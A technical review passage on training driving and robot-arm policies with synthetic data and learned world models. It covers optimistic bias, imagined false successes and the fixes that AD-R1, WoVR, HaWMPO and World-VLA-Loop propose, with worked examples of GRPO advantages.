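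The low errors in Hopper are not evidence that a high target improves accuracy, because GTA generates whole sequences, which alone greatly reduces error. When Lee and colleagues shortened its sequences to single transitions in HalfCheetah, dynamics error was at least five times as high as with sequences of more than 16 steps.

GTA's gains are largest when the log is poor but contains a few good examples. One test mixed 200,000 mediocre HalfCheetah transitions with 10,000 expert ones. TD3+BC scored 42.7 on the mixture and 29.2 when the researchers duplicated the expert part. When GTA generated variations on the expert trajectories, the score rose to 69.3. With only the expert transitions, GTA reached 36.3, so the mediocre data evidently helped the generator learn how the simulated body moves.

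Synthetic data generated without a reward target can make a policy worse. In the simplest of the AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, IQL scored 58.8 on the log alone, 17.1 with data from SynthER, which sets no target, and 66.5 with data from GTA, which does. The two methods also differ in other ways, and Lee and colleagues attribute part of the gain to learning from sequences.

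Generated data can also be steered toward a target other than high return. Policy-guided diffusion, as Ding and colleagues describe it, trains an unconditional model on the log and steers its samples toward actions that the current policy would take. This addresses a weakness of return targets, which may produce trajectories made up of actions the policy would never choose. It also lets the policy partly influence its own training data, which Lee and colleagues deliberately avoid by finishing data generation before policy training starts.

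### Why performance rises, flattens or falls

The worked example suggests a simple way to tell the cases apart. Let $m(y)$ be the typical action that results from a target $y$, and $f(m)$ its true return. The effect of raising the target slightly is

$$\frac{d}{dy} f(m(y)) = f'(m)\,m'(y),$$

the effect of the target on behaviour multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on the real return.

Performance rises when both factors are positive. This is most likely when the policy that produced the log has plenty of room to improve and the generator can assemble something better from its training data. HalfCheetah medium is an example, because its log comes from a policy with about half the expert score.

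Performance levels off as the target reward rises if the target has almost no effect on the policy's behaviour, or if changes in behaviour have almost no effect on performance. The second explanation is plausible for Walker2d medium-expert, where the policies already outperform the expert. The first may apply to Hopper medium, where Ding and colleagues' scores stay near 0.63, too far below expert level for a performance ceiling to explain them. TD3+BC's penalty on unusual actions may have kept the policy from changing much even though the samples changed. Performance can also level off without a target if the policy trains too long in a fixed world model.

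Performance falls when raising the reward target still changes the behaviour, but now for the worse. Performance will fall more steeply if the generator also predicts safe outcomes for dangerous actions, as some driving models do.

Real returns alone can't distinguish the two kinds of plateau. A study would need to raise the target in steps and, at each step, measure how aggressive the samples are, how much they violate the real dynamics, and what return the trained policy earns. Li and colleagues' Hopper experiment and Ding and colleagues' policy tests measure real returns as the target rises, but not the other two quantities. Lee and colleagues' comparisons cover all three, but across generation methods rather than increasing targets.

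For a new task, Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by the quality of the log. If little is known about it, they recommend μ = 0.25 and α = 1.1. With those values, TD3+BC averaged 79.9 across all nine locomotion logs, compared with 76.9 without synthetic data and 84.6 when they tuned the settings for each log. If the log is known to be poor, they recommend asking for higher rewards. On the six logs without expert data, α = 1.3 raised the average from 64.8 to 71.9 with μ at 0.5 and to 74.0 with μ at 0.75. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores; the paper prints 72.2 and 79.1.) The extra noise at μ = 0.75 raised the average only because the score on Hopper medium-replay rose from 77 to 97. The other five logs together lost about 8 points, most of them on Hopper medium, where the score fell from 68 to 62.

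## Driving models that predict safe outcomes for dangerous plans

Driving logs contain very few crashes, so a world model trained on them often generates a safe future for a plan that should end in a crash. *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this optimistic bias. The model may remove a pedestrian from the car's path, or turn a lawn the car would cross into asphalt.

One likely cause is that, in logs of safe driving, any space the car moves into is empty when it arrives. A model that has learned "wherever the car goes, the way is clear" makes no error on such logs, just as the corridor model made none by predicting that the door opens after every action on tile 3. When a dangerous plan would take the car into an obstacle, the model can keep the way clear by predicting either that the obstacle is gone or that the car leaves the planned path.

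*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found both errors in a test on recorded collisions. Each model received the current scene and the path the car actually took, but not how other road users would move. The models rarely generated the collision. In one recording, a van crossed the car's path and the two collided. One model, Vista, made the van vanish, and another, GEM, stopped the car although the path it had been given continued. Missing a collision isn't always an error, since the model's input doesn't show what other drivers will do. These two predictions were errors because a van can't vanish, and because GEM's prediction no longer followed the plan it was supposed to evaluate.

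### From a dangerous plan to a policy update

Yan and colleagues use a world model to refine policies that have already learned to drive by imitation. The model represents the scene as a grid of 0.4-metre cubes, each labelled as road, building, vehicle and so on. It takes a planned path and the past two seconds of grids, and generates six future grids, half a second apart.

Suppose a van has stopped ahead and the policy proposes four plans: drive on, change lanes, brake gently or brake hard. The real groups contain 8 or 64 plans. With a biased model, the plan to drive on goes through these steps.

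1. The model receives the recent grids, which contain the van, and the plan to drive on.
2. It generates future grids in which the van's cubes are empty and the car continues.
3. A program looks for overlap between the car and other objects, which would cost at least 20 points. It finds none and awards points for progress.
4. The update compares each plan's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group, using the advantage

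$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

and makes plans with positive advantages more probable.

If progress earns the four plans 3, 2, 1 and 0 points and a crash costs exactly 20, the results are:

| Plan | Reward, biased model | Advantage | Reward, accurate model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 3 | +1.34 | −17 | −1.72 |
| Change lanes | 2 | +0.45 | 2 | +0.70 |
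| Brake gently | 1 | −0.45 | 1 | +0.57 |
| Brake hard | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | +0.45 |

The missing van reverses the direction of the update for three of the four plans. The biased model's rewards for braking are correct, but the policy still learns to brake less. A second term in the training loss limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the original.

### Turning safe recordings into crashes

Yan and colleagues' remedy is to add failures to the world model's training data. They start with safe recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and use its annotations to separate the car, the other road users and the fixed surroundings. A program then chooses a target for the car to hit or drive onto. This can be a point just off the road, a solid object such as a wall, or the predicted position of another road user. The new position after $k$ of $K$ steps is

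$$p_{t+k} = (1-\gamma_k)\,p^{(k)}_{\text{inertial}} + \gamma_k\,p^{(k)}_{\text{intercept}}, \qquad \gamma_k = (k/K)^2,$$

where the inertial position continues the car's previous motion and the intercept position lies on a straight line to the target. With six steps, γ is 0.03 at the first, 0.25 at the third and 1 at the last, so the car drifts toward the target instead of turning sharply. If a wall is 3 metres to the side, the car has moved about 0.4 metres sideways after 1.5 seconds and reaches the wall after 3. Its sideways acceleration peaks at about 2 m/s², which any ordinary car can manage.

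To get the correct future for this new path, the program shifts the recorded future grids to match the car's new position, so everything else in the scene moves exactly as it did in the recording.

This produced 1,800 clips, of which 40% are collisions with other road users, 30% are collisions with fixed objects, and 30% leave the road. Training draws 80% of its samples from the real recordings and 20% from these clips. Yan and colleagues also changed the model to emphasise the parts of the scene along the planned path, and added a penalty for when the generated car departs from that path, as it did in the stop that GEM generated.

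They named the resulting model the Impartial World Model and tested it on their Risk Foreseeing Benchmark, a separate set of 450 clips with unsafe paths. Each score is the volume shared by the predicted and correct objects, as a percentage of their combined volume.

| World model | Whole scene | Around the car's path | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME, safe data only | 21.0 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
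| I²-World, safe data only | 30.9 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| Impartial World Model | 40.2 | 45.9 | 25.1 |

The middle column, which covers the space where a crash would happen, has the largest improvement. But overlap scores don't distinguish a missing obstacle from a misplaced one. If a model predicted a 2-metre-wide van perfectly except for placing it 1.3 metres to one side, the overlap would be only 21%. The benchmark's failures are also synthetic, so of the three models, only the Impartial World Model had trained on similar examples.

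### Did the policies drive better?

Yan and colleagues tested the refined policies on NavSim, a benchmark that scores four-second plans in recorded traffic. NavSim first takes a weighted average of three marks between 0 and 1: time left before a possible collision (weight 5), progress (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2). It then multiplies this average by a mark for avoiding at-fault collisions and another for staying on the drivable area. A plan scores zero if the car leaves the drivable area or is at fault in hitting another road user.

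| Policy | No collision | On the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 98.2 | 96.2 | 82.2 | 88.1 |
| DiffusionDrive + AD-R1 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 84.8 | 89.8 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation only | 98.1 | 94.7 | 80.9 | 86.5 |
| ReCogDrive, its own reinforcement learning | 97.9 | 97.3 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation + AD-R1 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 87.5 | 91.9 |

The reported gain of 1.1 points for ReCogDrive is relative to the version trained with its own reinforcement learning. AD-R1 started from the imitation-only policy, and the gain over that policy is 5.4 points. Collisions changed little. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.6%, a difference of about 24 scenes in NavSim's standard test set of 12,146.

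A comparison of world models gives the strongest evidence that the bias harms policies. Refining DiffusionDrive with I²-World lowered its score from 88.1 to 85.3. Adding the synthetic failures to the world model's training data, with no other change, raised the score to 89.1. The changes to the model then raised it to 89.3, and more detailed rewards raised it to 89.8. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

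Yan and colleagues describe NavSim as closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions affect what happens next. *World Engine* (2026) classifies NavSim's score as open-loop, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. The gains therefore don't show how the refined policies would perform in traffic that reacts to them.

### Failures from a simulator

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) takes its examples of failed driving from CARLA, a driving simulator. One simulated driver follows an expert policy, while another picks its steering and speed at random. The dataset combines 88,000 CARLA clips with 85,000 from NavSim and 4 million from online driving videos. CARLA's images look artificial, but it simulates what happens when a car leaves the road or hits something. The real videos show what actual streets look like.

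Adding the CARLA clips made the generated car follow a given path more closely on recordings from Waymo, a dataset not used in training. The error fell from 1.18 to 0.86. Vista's error was 1.89, and the measuring tool gave an error of 0.58 on the real video. Those paths came from safe driving. For unsafe paths, Yang and colleagues asked people to compare the models' videos, and the participants most often preferred ReSim's for both realism and path-following.

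They also used the model to choose between two policies' plans in 300 scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. A separate network, trained on CARLA's penalties, scored the video the model generated for each plan.

| Method of choosing | NavSim score |
|---|---|
| Always the first policy | 47.7 |
| Always the second policy | 47.2 |
| Average the two plans | 66.8 |
| Vista's reward | 59.2 |
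| ReSim without CARLA data | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

If each scene counts about equally, ReSim picked the better plan roughly 79% of the time, compared with 74% without the CARLA data. The difference is about 14 scenes, so the evidence that adding the CARLA failures helps is modest. Averaging the two plans, which requires no world model, beat choosing between them by Vista's reward. Yang and colleagues leave training a policy inside ReSim to future work, so their results don't show whether ReSim would stay reliable with a policy that learns to exploit its errors.

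### Rebuilt scenes with different traffic

World Engine looks for failures similar to those a policy already produces. A base policy first plans a path for each recorded scene, and a simple simulator flags the plans that hit something or leave the road. This step found 5,340 scenes in the public experiment. The system then rebuilds each scene in 3D from the camera and laser data, so it can render views from positions the original car never occupied. A diffusion model generates new movements for the other vehicles, and the policy trains on the resulting rollouts and real logs.

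There are two ways to vary the traffic. One moves each nearby vehicle's destination by up to a metre. The other picks a vehicle close to the car and gives it nearly the same destination as the car, so that their paths are likely to conflict. A separate program, rather than the diffusion model, determines whether the car crashes. It moves the car according to a model of vehicle motion and checks whether its outline overlaps another, so a van in the way can't disappear. The traffic, especially pedestrians and cyclists, may still be unrealistic, and the images deteriorate when the car strays far from the recorded route.

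Training seems to work better when the failures are chosen to suit the policy. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) generated dangerous scenes against particular planners. Training DiffusionDrive on scenes generated against it cut its collision rate in a crash test by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5% to 19.2%. Scenes generated against another planner cut the rate by only 6.7 points. A fixed collection of failures may therefore become less useful as the policy changes.

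### Possible crashes and impossible ones

A driving model needs to predict crashes that could really happen, such as hitting a van that cuts in. It must not predict crashes in which a van appears from nowhere or accelerates harder than its tyres allow. Training on impossible crashes could teach a policy to brake for dangers that don't exist.

Making a crash plausible usually means changing what someone does without changing the physics. *CounterScene* (2026) finds the vehicle whose yielding kept a recorded scene safe and removes its safety margin. The baseline methods often left the scene harmless or added random disturbances that made vehicles veer off course. World Engine passes its generated paths through a controller that corrects impossible motion. It then rejects scenes in which vehicles leave the road or a collision is unavoidable from the start.

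In AD-R1's synthetic failures, the car's approach is usually plausible but the impact is not. Because the program shifts the recorded future without recalculating it, the car slides into the wall or the other vehicle, and both keep their shape. This triggers the collision penalty, but the model can't learn what happens after an impact. The other driver also never brakes or swerves, so some of these crashes might have been avoidable. The path formula doesn't limit acceleration. Reaching a target 20 metres to the side in three seconds would require about 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide.

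Even an accurate model can miss a real crash if its predictions are too far apart in time. AD-R1's grids are half a second apart, and a car at 54 km/h travels 7.5 metres in that time. If the car is 4.5 metres long, there is a 3-metre stretch of road between its two positions that it doesn't cover in either grid. A pedestrian standing there would be run over, but the car and the pedestrian wouldn't overlap in either grid, so the program would miss the crash unless it also checked the positions in between.

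### Could added failures make a policy too cautious?

Every synthetic path in AD-R1's training pool ends in failure. A model could therefore learn that any unusual path, even a sensible swerve around an obstacle, leads to a crash. The risk is reduced because the model has to predict where everything in the scene will be, not just whether there will be a crash. ReSim's random driver probably provides some unusual manoeuvres that end harmlessly. AD-R1 could add similar examples by generating paths that depart from the recording but hit nothing.

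Progress rose along with safety on NavSim, so the results show no general increase in caution. But the refined DiffusionDrive's score varied with the share of synthetic samples. It was 88.2 at 10%, 89.8 at 20% and 87.4 at 50%. The score at 50% was below the model's 88.1 before refinement, even though the world model's overlap score near the car's path was slightly higher at 50% than at 20%. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to the simplified physics of the synthetic clips. Excessive caution could also lower the score, but they don't report progress separately for these mixtures.

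The reward also affects safety. When Yan and colleagues removed the rewards for progress and speed, the policy's collision rate rose to 2.0% and its score fell to 76.8.

*World Engine* tests this more directly. It reports success (no collision and no departure from the road) separately from progress, across 288 rare, dangerous scenes in which the other vehicles react to the car.

| Training after imitation | Success, % | Progress | Overall score |
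|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Rare recorded scenes | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive rollouts, no generated traffic | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The synthetic replays produced a policy that avoided most failures but made much less progress, which is consistent with excessive caution. The full system had slightly more success and about the same progress as the original policy. Generated traffic still reduced progress, which was 9 points higher without it. Some of that slowing may have been necessary to avoid the additional crashes.

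These scenes last only four seconds, so a car can succeed by stopping. A stationary car gets an overall score of 7/12, or 58.3 out of 100, if it gets full marks for everything except progress. The original policy scored 61.0. A longer test would show whether the car starts moving again once the danger has passed, and harmless scenes would show how often it brakes without a reason.

*Jev with Foresight* (2026) measures such errors in the world model itself. On replayed real traffic, its model detected 93% of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 10% of safe ones. A method that assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity detected about as many dangerous actions but raised false alarms for 17% of safe ones. If only one action in a hundred is dangerous, even a 10% rate means that about 91% of alarms will be false.

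Better detection didn't produce fewer crashes in that study. The car collided in 2.8% of episodes with the world model and in 1.8% with the constant-velocity rule. The difference comes from a few episodes and may be due to chance, but the result shows why a detection score can't replace a driving test.

### Tests on real roads

The company comma.ai has put policies trained in a learned world model into a driver-assistance system. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained policies in two kinds of simulation. One shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint, and the other generates new images with a world model. The world model receives information from later in the recording, a technique they call future anchoring. If the policy drifts out of its lane, the model generates a path back to where the human driver went.

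Future anchoring builds in a safe ending, so this model is poorly suited to predicting a crash. That does less harm here than in AD-R1, because the policy learns from examples of recovery rather than from rewards for predicted crash-free drives. The model also only partly reproduced the specified deviations, so the policy may have trained on smaller mistakes than intended.

Goff and colleagues tested the policies in simulation and then with 500 users on real roads. The policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise-control system controlled the speed. The field test therefore shows that a policy trained this way can steer a real car under supervision, but it didn't test whether the policy would brake for a stopped van. The company's release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, the first version to use this training method, still listed end-to-end speed control as experimental.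 The company describes the later *openpilot 0.11* as the first robotics agent trained entirely in a learned simulation.

World Engine's developers also tested their method on Huawei's driving system, whose base policy had trained on 80,000 hours of recordings. About a sixth of the clips in the additional training were synthetic, close to AD-R1's 20%. In simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% across 643 rare cases, and collisions with moving road users fell by 13.2% across 10,986 ordinary ones. The published safety measures don't include unnecessary braking or lost progress.

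On about 200 kilometres of roads in Shanghai, the improved policy needed no safety intervention and the base policy needed one, after it failed to respond to a car merging into its lane. The distance is too short to show that the improved policy is safer. If the base policy needs an average of one intervention per 200 kilometres, and interventions occur at random, it would still have a 37% chance of completing the route without any.

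## Robot policies trained on imagined successes

Driving models with an optimistic bias wrongly predict that the road ahead will be clear. Video models of robot arms make a similar error when they show a missed grasp succeeding. If the gripper closes a centimetre to the side of a cup and then rises, the real cup stays on the table, but the generated video shows it rising with the gripper. A policy trained on this false success earns a reward for the missed grasp and becomes more likely to miss again.

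The policies in this section are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the toaster", and output arm movements. They first learn by copying demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve on the demonstrations, but on a physical robot someone has to reset the scene after every attempt and watch for damage. Training in a world model avoids this work. It also lets many attempts start from the same scene, which is hard to arrange on a real table.

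### From a generated video to a reward

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *WMPO*, describe a training loop that several later systems share.

1. The program takes the opening frames of a recorded attempt.
2. The policy receives the latest frames and the instruction, and outputs the next eight actions.
3. A video diffusion model receives the last four frames and those actions, and generates the next eight frames.
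4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the video reaches its maximum length.
5. A classifier slides an eight-frame window along the video. If any window looks enough like the end of a successful attempt, the rollout gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets 0.
6. An update makes the actions in rewarded rollouts more probable.

The classifier is trained on real attempts, with the last clip of each successful attempt as a positive example and all other clips as negative ones. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed successes and false alarms, was above 0.95 on every task, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that this effectively mitigates reward hacking. But the classifier only determines whether a video shows a success. The video of the rising cup does show one, so the label is correct for the video but wrong for the actions, and a better classifier wouldn't fix this. Because one window judged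 successful is enough, a brief error in the video can earn the full reward.

A likely cause is that the training data contains few failures. Zhu and colleagues pretrained their video model on a large collection of robot recordings, most of which show successful attempts. They then fine-tuned it on 128 or 1,280 of the policy's own attempts so that it would also learn what the policy's failures look like.

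The loop can work well despite these errors. On four tasks in the Mimicgen simulator, average success rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280. Updating the policy directly on the same attempts gave only 33.2% and 37.1%. The policy also learned to recover from mistakes. When the original policy knocked a square part against the stick it was supposed to go on, it kept pushing until time ran out. The improved policy lifted the part, realigned it and tried again.

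### One false success in a group of four

WMPO and most of the systems below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates $G$ rollouts from the same starting scene. As in AD-R1, each rollout's advantage $\hat A_i$ is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. The update then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\bigr),$$

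where $T_i$ is the number of steps in rollout $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every action in the rollout, and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by much more than a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ in one update.

Suppose a policy only decides when to close the gripper. In one of four rollouts, it closes the gripper early and misses the cup. In the other three, it closes the gripper late, succeeding twice and failing once. The model predicts the three late outcomes correctly but wrongly predicts that the early attempt succeeds.

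| Gripper closes | Real outcome | Advantage | Outcome in the model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Failure | −1.00 | Success | +0.58 |
| Late | Success | +1.00 | Success | +0.58 |
| Late | Success | +1.00 | Success | +0.58 |
| Late | Failure | −1.00 | Failure | −1.73 |

If the rollouts are equally long, the first step of the update favours whichever choice has the positive total. With the real outcomes, closing late totals +1.00 and closing early −1.00. With the model's outcomes, closing late totals −0.58 and closing early +0.58. One false success has reversed the update, so the policy learns to close the gripper early, even though the only attempt at closing early failed. The fourth rollout, though correctly labelled, contributes to this reversal because it is now the only failure in the group and so counts more heavily against closing late.

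When every rollout in a group has the same outcome, all the advantages are zero. WMPO discards such groups and generates more until the batch is full. This keeps uninformative groups from weakening the update, but it can also raise the share of false successes in the batch. Suppose a policy never actually completes a task, but the model shows 2% of its failures as successes. In groups of eight, about 15% of groups contain at least one false success. After WMPO discards the other groups, false successes make up 13% of the remaining rollouts and supply all of the positive advantages.

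### How WoVR controls its video model

*WoVR* treats this as a problem of reliability and changes three parts of the loop.

The first is the video model's input, which at each step consists of the first frame of the attempt and the four most recent frames. The recent frames are usually the model's own output, so errors in them can build up. The first frame is a real image and gives the model a fixed reference for the scene's layout and appearance. During training, the program adds slight noise to the recent frames only, so that the model learns to cope with imperfect input.

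These changes clearly improve the pictures. After 512 frames, removing the first frame from the input raised the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the gap between real and generated images, from 36.7 to 73.9. Removing the added noise instead raised it to 44.7. In some videos from the weaker versions, objects drifted or disappeared. These tests covered 24 recorded attempts in one set of simulated tasks and didn't measure whether policies improved.

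WoVR's second change is to start some rollouts from real frames recorded shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail. If the decisive grasp comes 200 frames into an attempt, a model that generates eight frames at a time has to produce 25 chunks before reaching it. With a 1% chance of an error in each chunk, 22% of rollouts would already be wrong by then. If the model had to generate only five chunks, 5% would be. To save effort, WoVR uses one starting time per task instead of one per attempt.

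WoVR also counts a rollout's steps only up to its first success, so an early success makes $T_i$ small and gives each action more weight. The paper presents this as a benefit because short rollouts around critical moments then dominate the update. But actions leading to an early false success get the same extra weight. If the false success appears after 40 steps, each action has four times the weight it would have in a 160-step rollout with the same advantage.

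The third change is to update the video model as the policy improves. WoVR first trains the video model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, then improves the policy inside it. The improved policy makes another 1,000 attempts outside the model. The video model trains on those too, and policy training continues.

### The results on LIBERO

The main comparison uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. The physics simulator stands in for the real world, so none of these figures comes from a physical robot. Every policy started by imitating one demonstration per task, and each improvement method could make up to 2,500 attempts in the simulator per set. The table gives success rates in percent.

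| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| GRPO in the simulator itself | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

Direct training gained little because it could use each of its 2,500 attempts for only one update, whereas a world model can generate as many rollouts as the computing budget allows. The differences were smaller when the starting policy had learned from the full set of demonstrations. Imitation then averaged 88.1%, direct training 89.7%, WMPO 92.4% and WoVR about 96%.

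WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks. *WoVR* attributes this to a less reliable world model, and a weak starting policy makes the problem worse. Suppose a model shows one in ten real failures as a success and shows every real success correctly. If a policy succeeds 13.8% of the time, 38% of its imagined successes are false. The policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 85.6% of the time on the same tasks, and at that rate only 1.7% would be false. A model that is reliable enough to improve a strong policy can therefore be too unreliable to improve a weak one.

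WoVR's video model has about 5 billion parameters and WMPO's has about 1.3 billion, so the comparison with WMPO doesn't show how much each of WoVR's changes contributed. In an appendix, WoVR reports tests on the Spatial and Object tasks with two of these changes removed separately.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| WoVR, no refresh, 1,500 attempts | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
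| WoVR, no refresh, 2,500 attempts | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| WoVR, refresh but no late starts | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| WoVR, complete | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

WoVR outscores WMPO by 15.9 points on these tasks. Removing the refresh lowers WoVR's score by 5.0 points, and removing the late starts lowers it by 2.8. If these effects add up, the larger video model, the anchored input and the remaining differences between the systems account for about 8 points. No experiment isolates the effect of model size. The table gives only one figure per version, so the smaller differences could partly reflect random variation in training.

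Refreshing the data with 1,000 attempts by the improved policy raised the average by 6.7 points, while another 1,000 attempts by the original policy raised it by 1.7. Extra data from the original policy can still help when there is little to begin with. WMPO, for example, improved when the number of attempts rose from 128 to 1,280.

### When the policy outgrows the model

A fixed world model is most accurate for the policy that supplied its data. As the policy improves, its mistakes change and no longer match those in the model's training data. For example, a policy that used to miss the cup by three centimetres may now miss by five millimetres, and the model may never have trained on such a near miss.

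This can make real performance level off even though imagined performance becomes perfect. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of real attempts. Of the 40% that fail, the model correctly shows 30% as failures and 10% as successes, so the imagined success rate is 70%. If training turns half of the failures the model shows into real successes and the other half into near misses that the model shows as successes, the imagined rate reaches 100% while the real rate is 75%. Every rollout then has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops learning. Its real success rate can also fall before then, because updates like the one in the four-rollout example replace good grasps with bad ones.

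The most direct evidence comes from *WoVR*, which plots success in the world model and in the LIBERO simulator during training. Before the world model was refreshed, imagined success could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind. Afterwards the two curves agreed better. A policy that had changed too much for the model to predict its results accurately would produce this gap, although the lag doesn't show that success in the simulator had stopped improving.

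*HaWMPO* reports simulator success rates at three points during training with a world model that never changes. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training, and the second is for the paper's method, which reduces the reward for doubtful video.

| Tasks | 80 steps | 120 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.6 / 73.2 | 64.6 / 74.4 | 69.2 / 77.2 |
| Object | 50.4 / 52.8 | 54.2 / 52.8 | 49.6 / 52.2 |
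| Goal | 60.4 / 60.2 | 62.4 / 60.6 | 64.0 / 61.6 |

With ordinary training, success on the Object tasks rose and then fell by 4.6 points, but success on the other two sets was still rising at 200 steps. If each figure comes from 500 test episodes, the standard error of the drop is about 3.2 points, so the drop could be due to chance. The table also omits the imagined success rates, which would show whether the policy still appeared to be improving inside the model. Saturation in a fixed model is plausible and partly documented, but these studies don't establish how common it is or when it begins.

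Besides refreshing the model, researchers can keep the policy close to the data. In *World4RL*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) froze their world model and limited the policy's random exploration by capping the standard deviation of its actions at 1, while a common implementation allows about 7.4. That reduces the number of unfamiliar actions, but it also limits what the policy can discover. Zhu and colleagues instead dropped the usual penalty for departing from the original policy, to encourage new behaviour.

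Adding an updated policy's rollouts to a world model's training data can correct errors in the model. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a physical robot arm to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy had developed a bad habit of moving in front of the cube, because the world model was inaccurate for such movements. Its real-world success rate had still risen from 26.7% to 40.0%, so a policy can exploit a model's errors and improve at the same time. The researchers then added the policy's own attempts to the model's training data, and the success rate reached 53.3% after a second round. On a task with a cup, the rate rose from 13.3% to 36.7% after the first round and 50.0% after the second.

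The second round restarted from the original imitation policy, so longer policy training can't explain the further gain, which must have come from the better world model or from chance. The second round added eight successes in 60 trials (30 for each of the two tasks), about one and a half standard errors. The total gain over imitation, from 12 to 31 successes, is much clearer. The published training curves for these tasks don't show when any saturation occurred, because the researchers measured them inside the world model.

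### Discounting doubtful video

HaWMPO leaves the world model's errors in place and reduces their influence. A separate network gives each generated chunk of eight frames a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. To obtain training targets, the researchers had the world model generate video for recorded actions and compared it with the real recording. They averaged four measures, which cover objects' appearance, depth, motion and image quality. During policy training, the reward becomes

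$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

The four-rollout example shows why that strength matters. Suppose the false success has a score of 0.8 and the two real successes have scores of 0.2. With α = 0.3, their rewards are 0.76, 0.94 and 0.94. The total advantage for closing early falls from +0.58 to +0.26, so the update still favors closing early. At α = 0.5 the two choices tie. At α = 1 the total for closing early is −0.70, so the update discourages it.

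The method can weaken a false success but can't turn it into a failure that counts as much as a real one. It also can't correct a good grasp that the model shows as a failure, since that reward is already zero. The formula applies to each chunk separately, so if the cup wrongly sticks to the gripper in one chunk and the success appears three chunks later, the later chunk may look reliable and keep most of its reward.

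On three LIBERO sets with a fixed world model, *HaWMPO* averaged 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for its reproduction of WoVR without the refresh. Most of the gain came from the Spatial tasks. On the Goal tasks, *HaWMPO* scored 61.6% at α = 0.3, below the reproduction's 64.0%, but 66.2% at α = 1. Choosing α for each set of tasks requires test runs outside the model. These scores aren't comparable with WoVR's own, because the reproduction reached only 49.6% on the Object tasks, while WoVR reported about 77% without the refresh.

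In a small test with 18 hallucinated chunks and 32 sound ones, the detector scored 0.94 at telling them apart, where guessing gives 0.5. Image quality alone scored 0.31, so the better-looking chunks were more often the hallucinated ones.

### Training the model on failures

World-VLA-Loop tries to stop the video model from generating false successes. Liu and colleagues collected attempts that nearly succeeded, such as grasps that narrowly missed. A near miss looks much like a success until the last moment, so the model has to learn which small differences in movement change the outcome. They pretrained the model on 35,000 simulated recordings and then used roughly 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. They also added a small network that predicts the reward from the video model's internal representation, and trained the two together.

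The researchers then checked how often the generated video ended with the same outcome as the real attempt. The table gives the percentage of matches.

| Version | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No near misses in training | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| No reward prediction | 68 | 70 | 80 |
| Complete | 92 | 90 | 90 |

Both changes had large effects. With equal numbers of successes and failures, random guessing would score 50, so without near misses the model's predictions of the physical robot's outcomes were close to chance. Even the complete model got about one outcome in ten wrong, and the table doesn't separate false successes from missed successes. The difference matters because only false successes reward a bad action.

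In LIBERO, training inside the complete model raised success on six tasks by an average of 12.7 points. Liu and colleagues left out the long tasks, which need 300 to 400 frames, because the video becomes too blurry at about that length.

*WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team, also trains on failures but uses the world model differently. The model predicts numerical features of the near future instead of video, and the policy never acts through a long imagined rollout. For each proposed chunk of actions, the model predicts the resulting features and measures their distance from those of a successful demonstration. The policy learns to copy the demonstrations while keeping that distance small. Avoiding long rollouts limits the accumulation of errors, but it also gives the policy no practice at recovering from a mistake several steps later.

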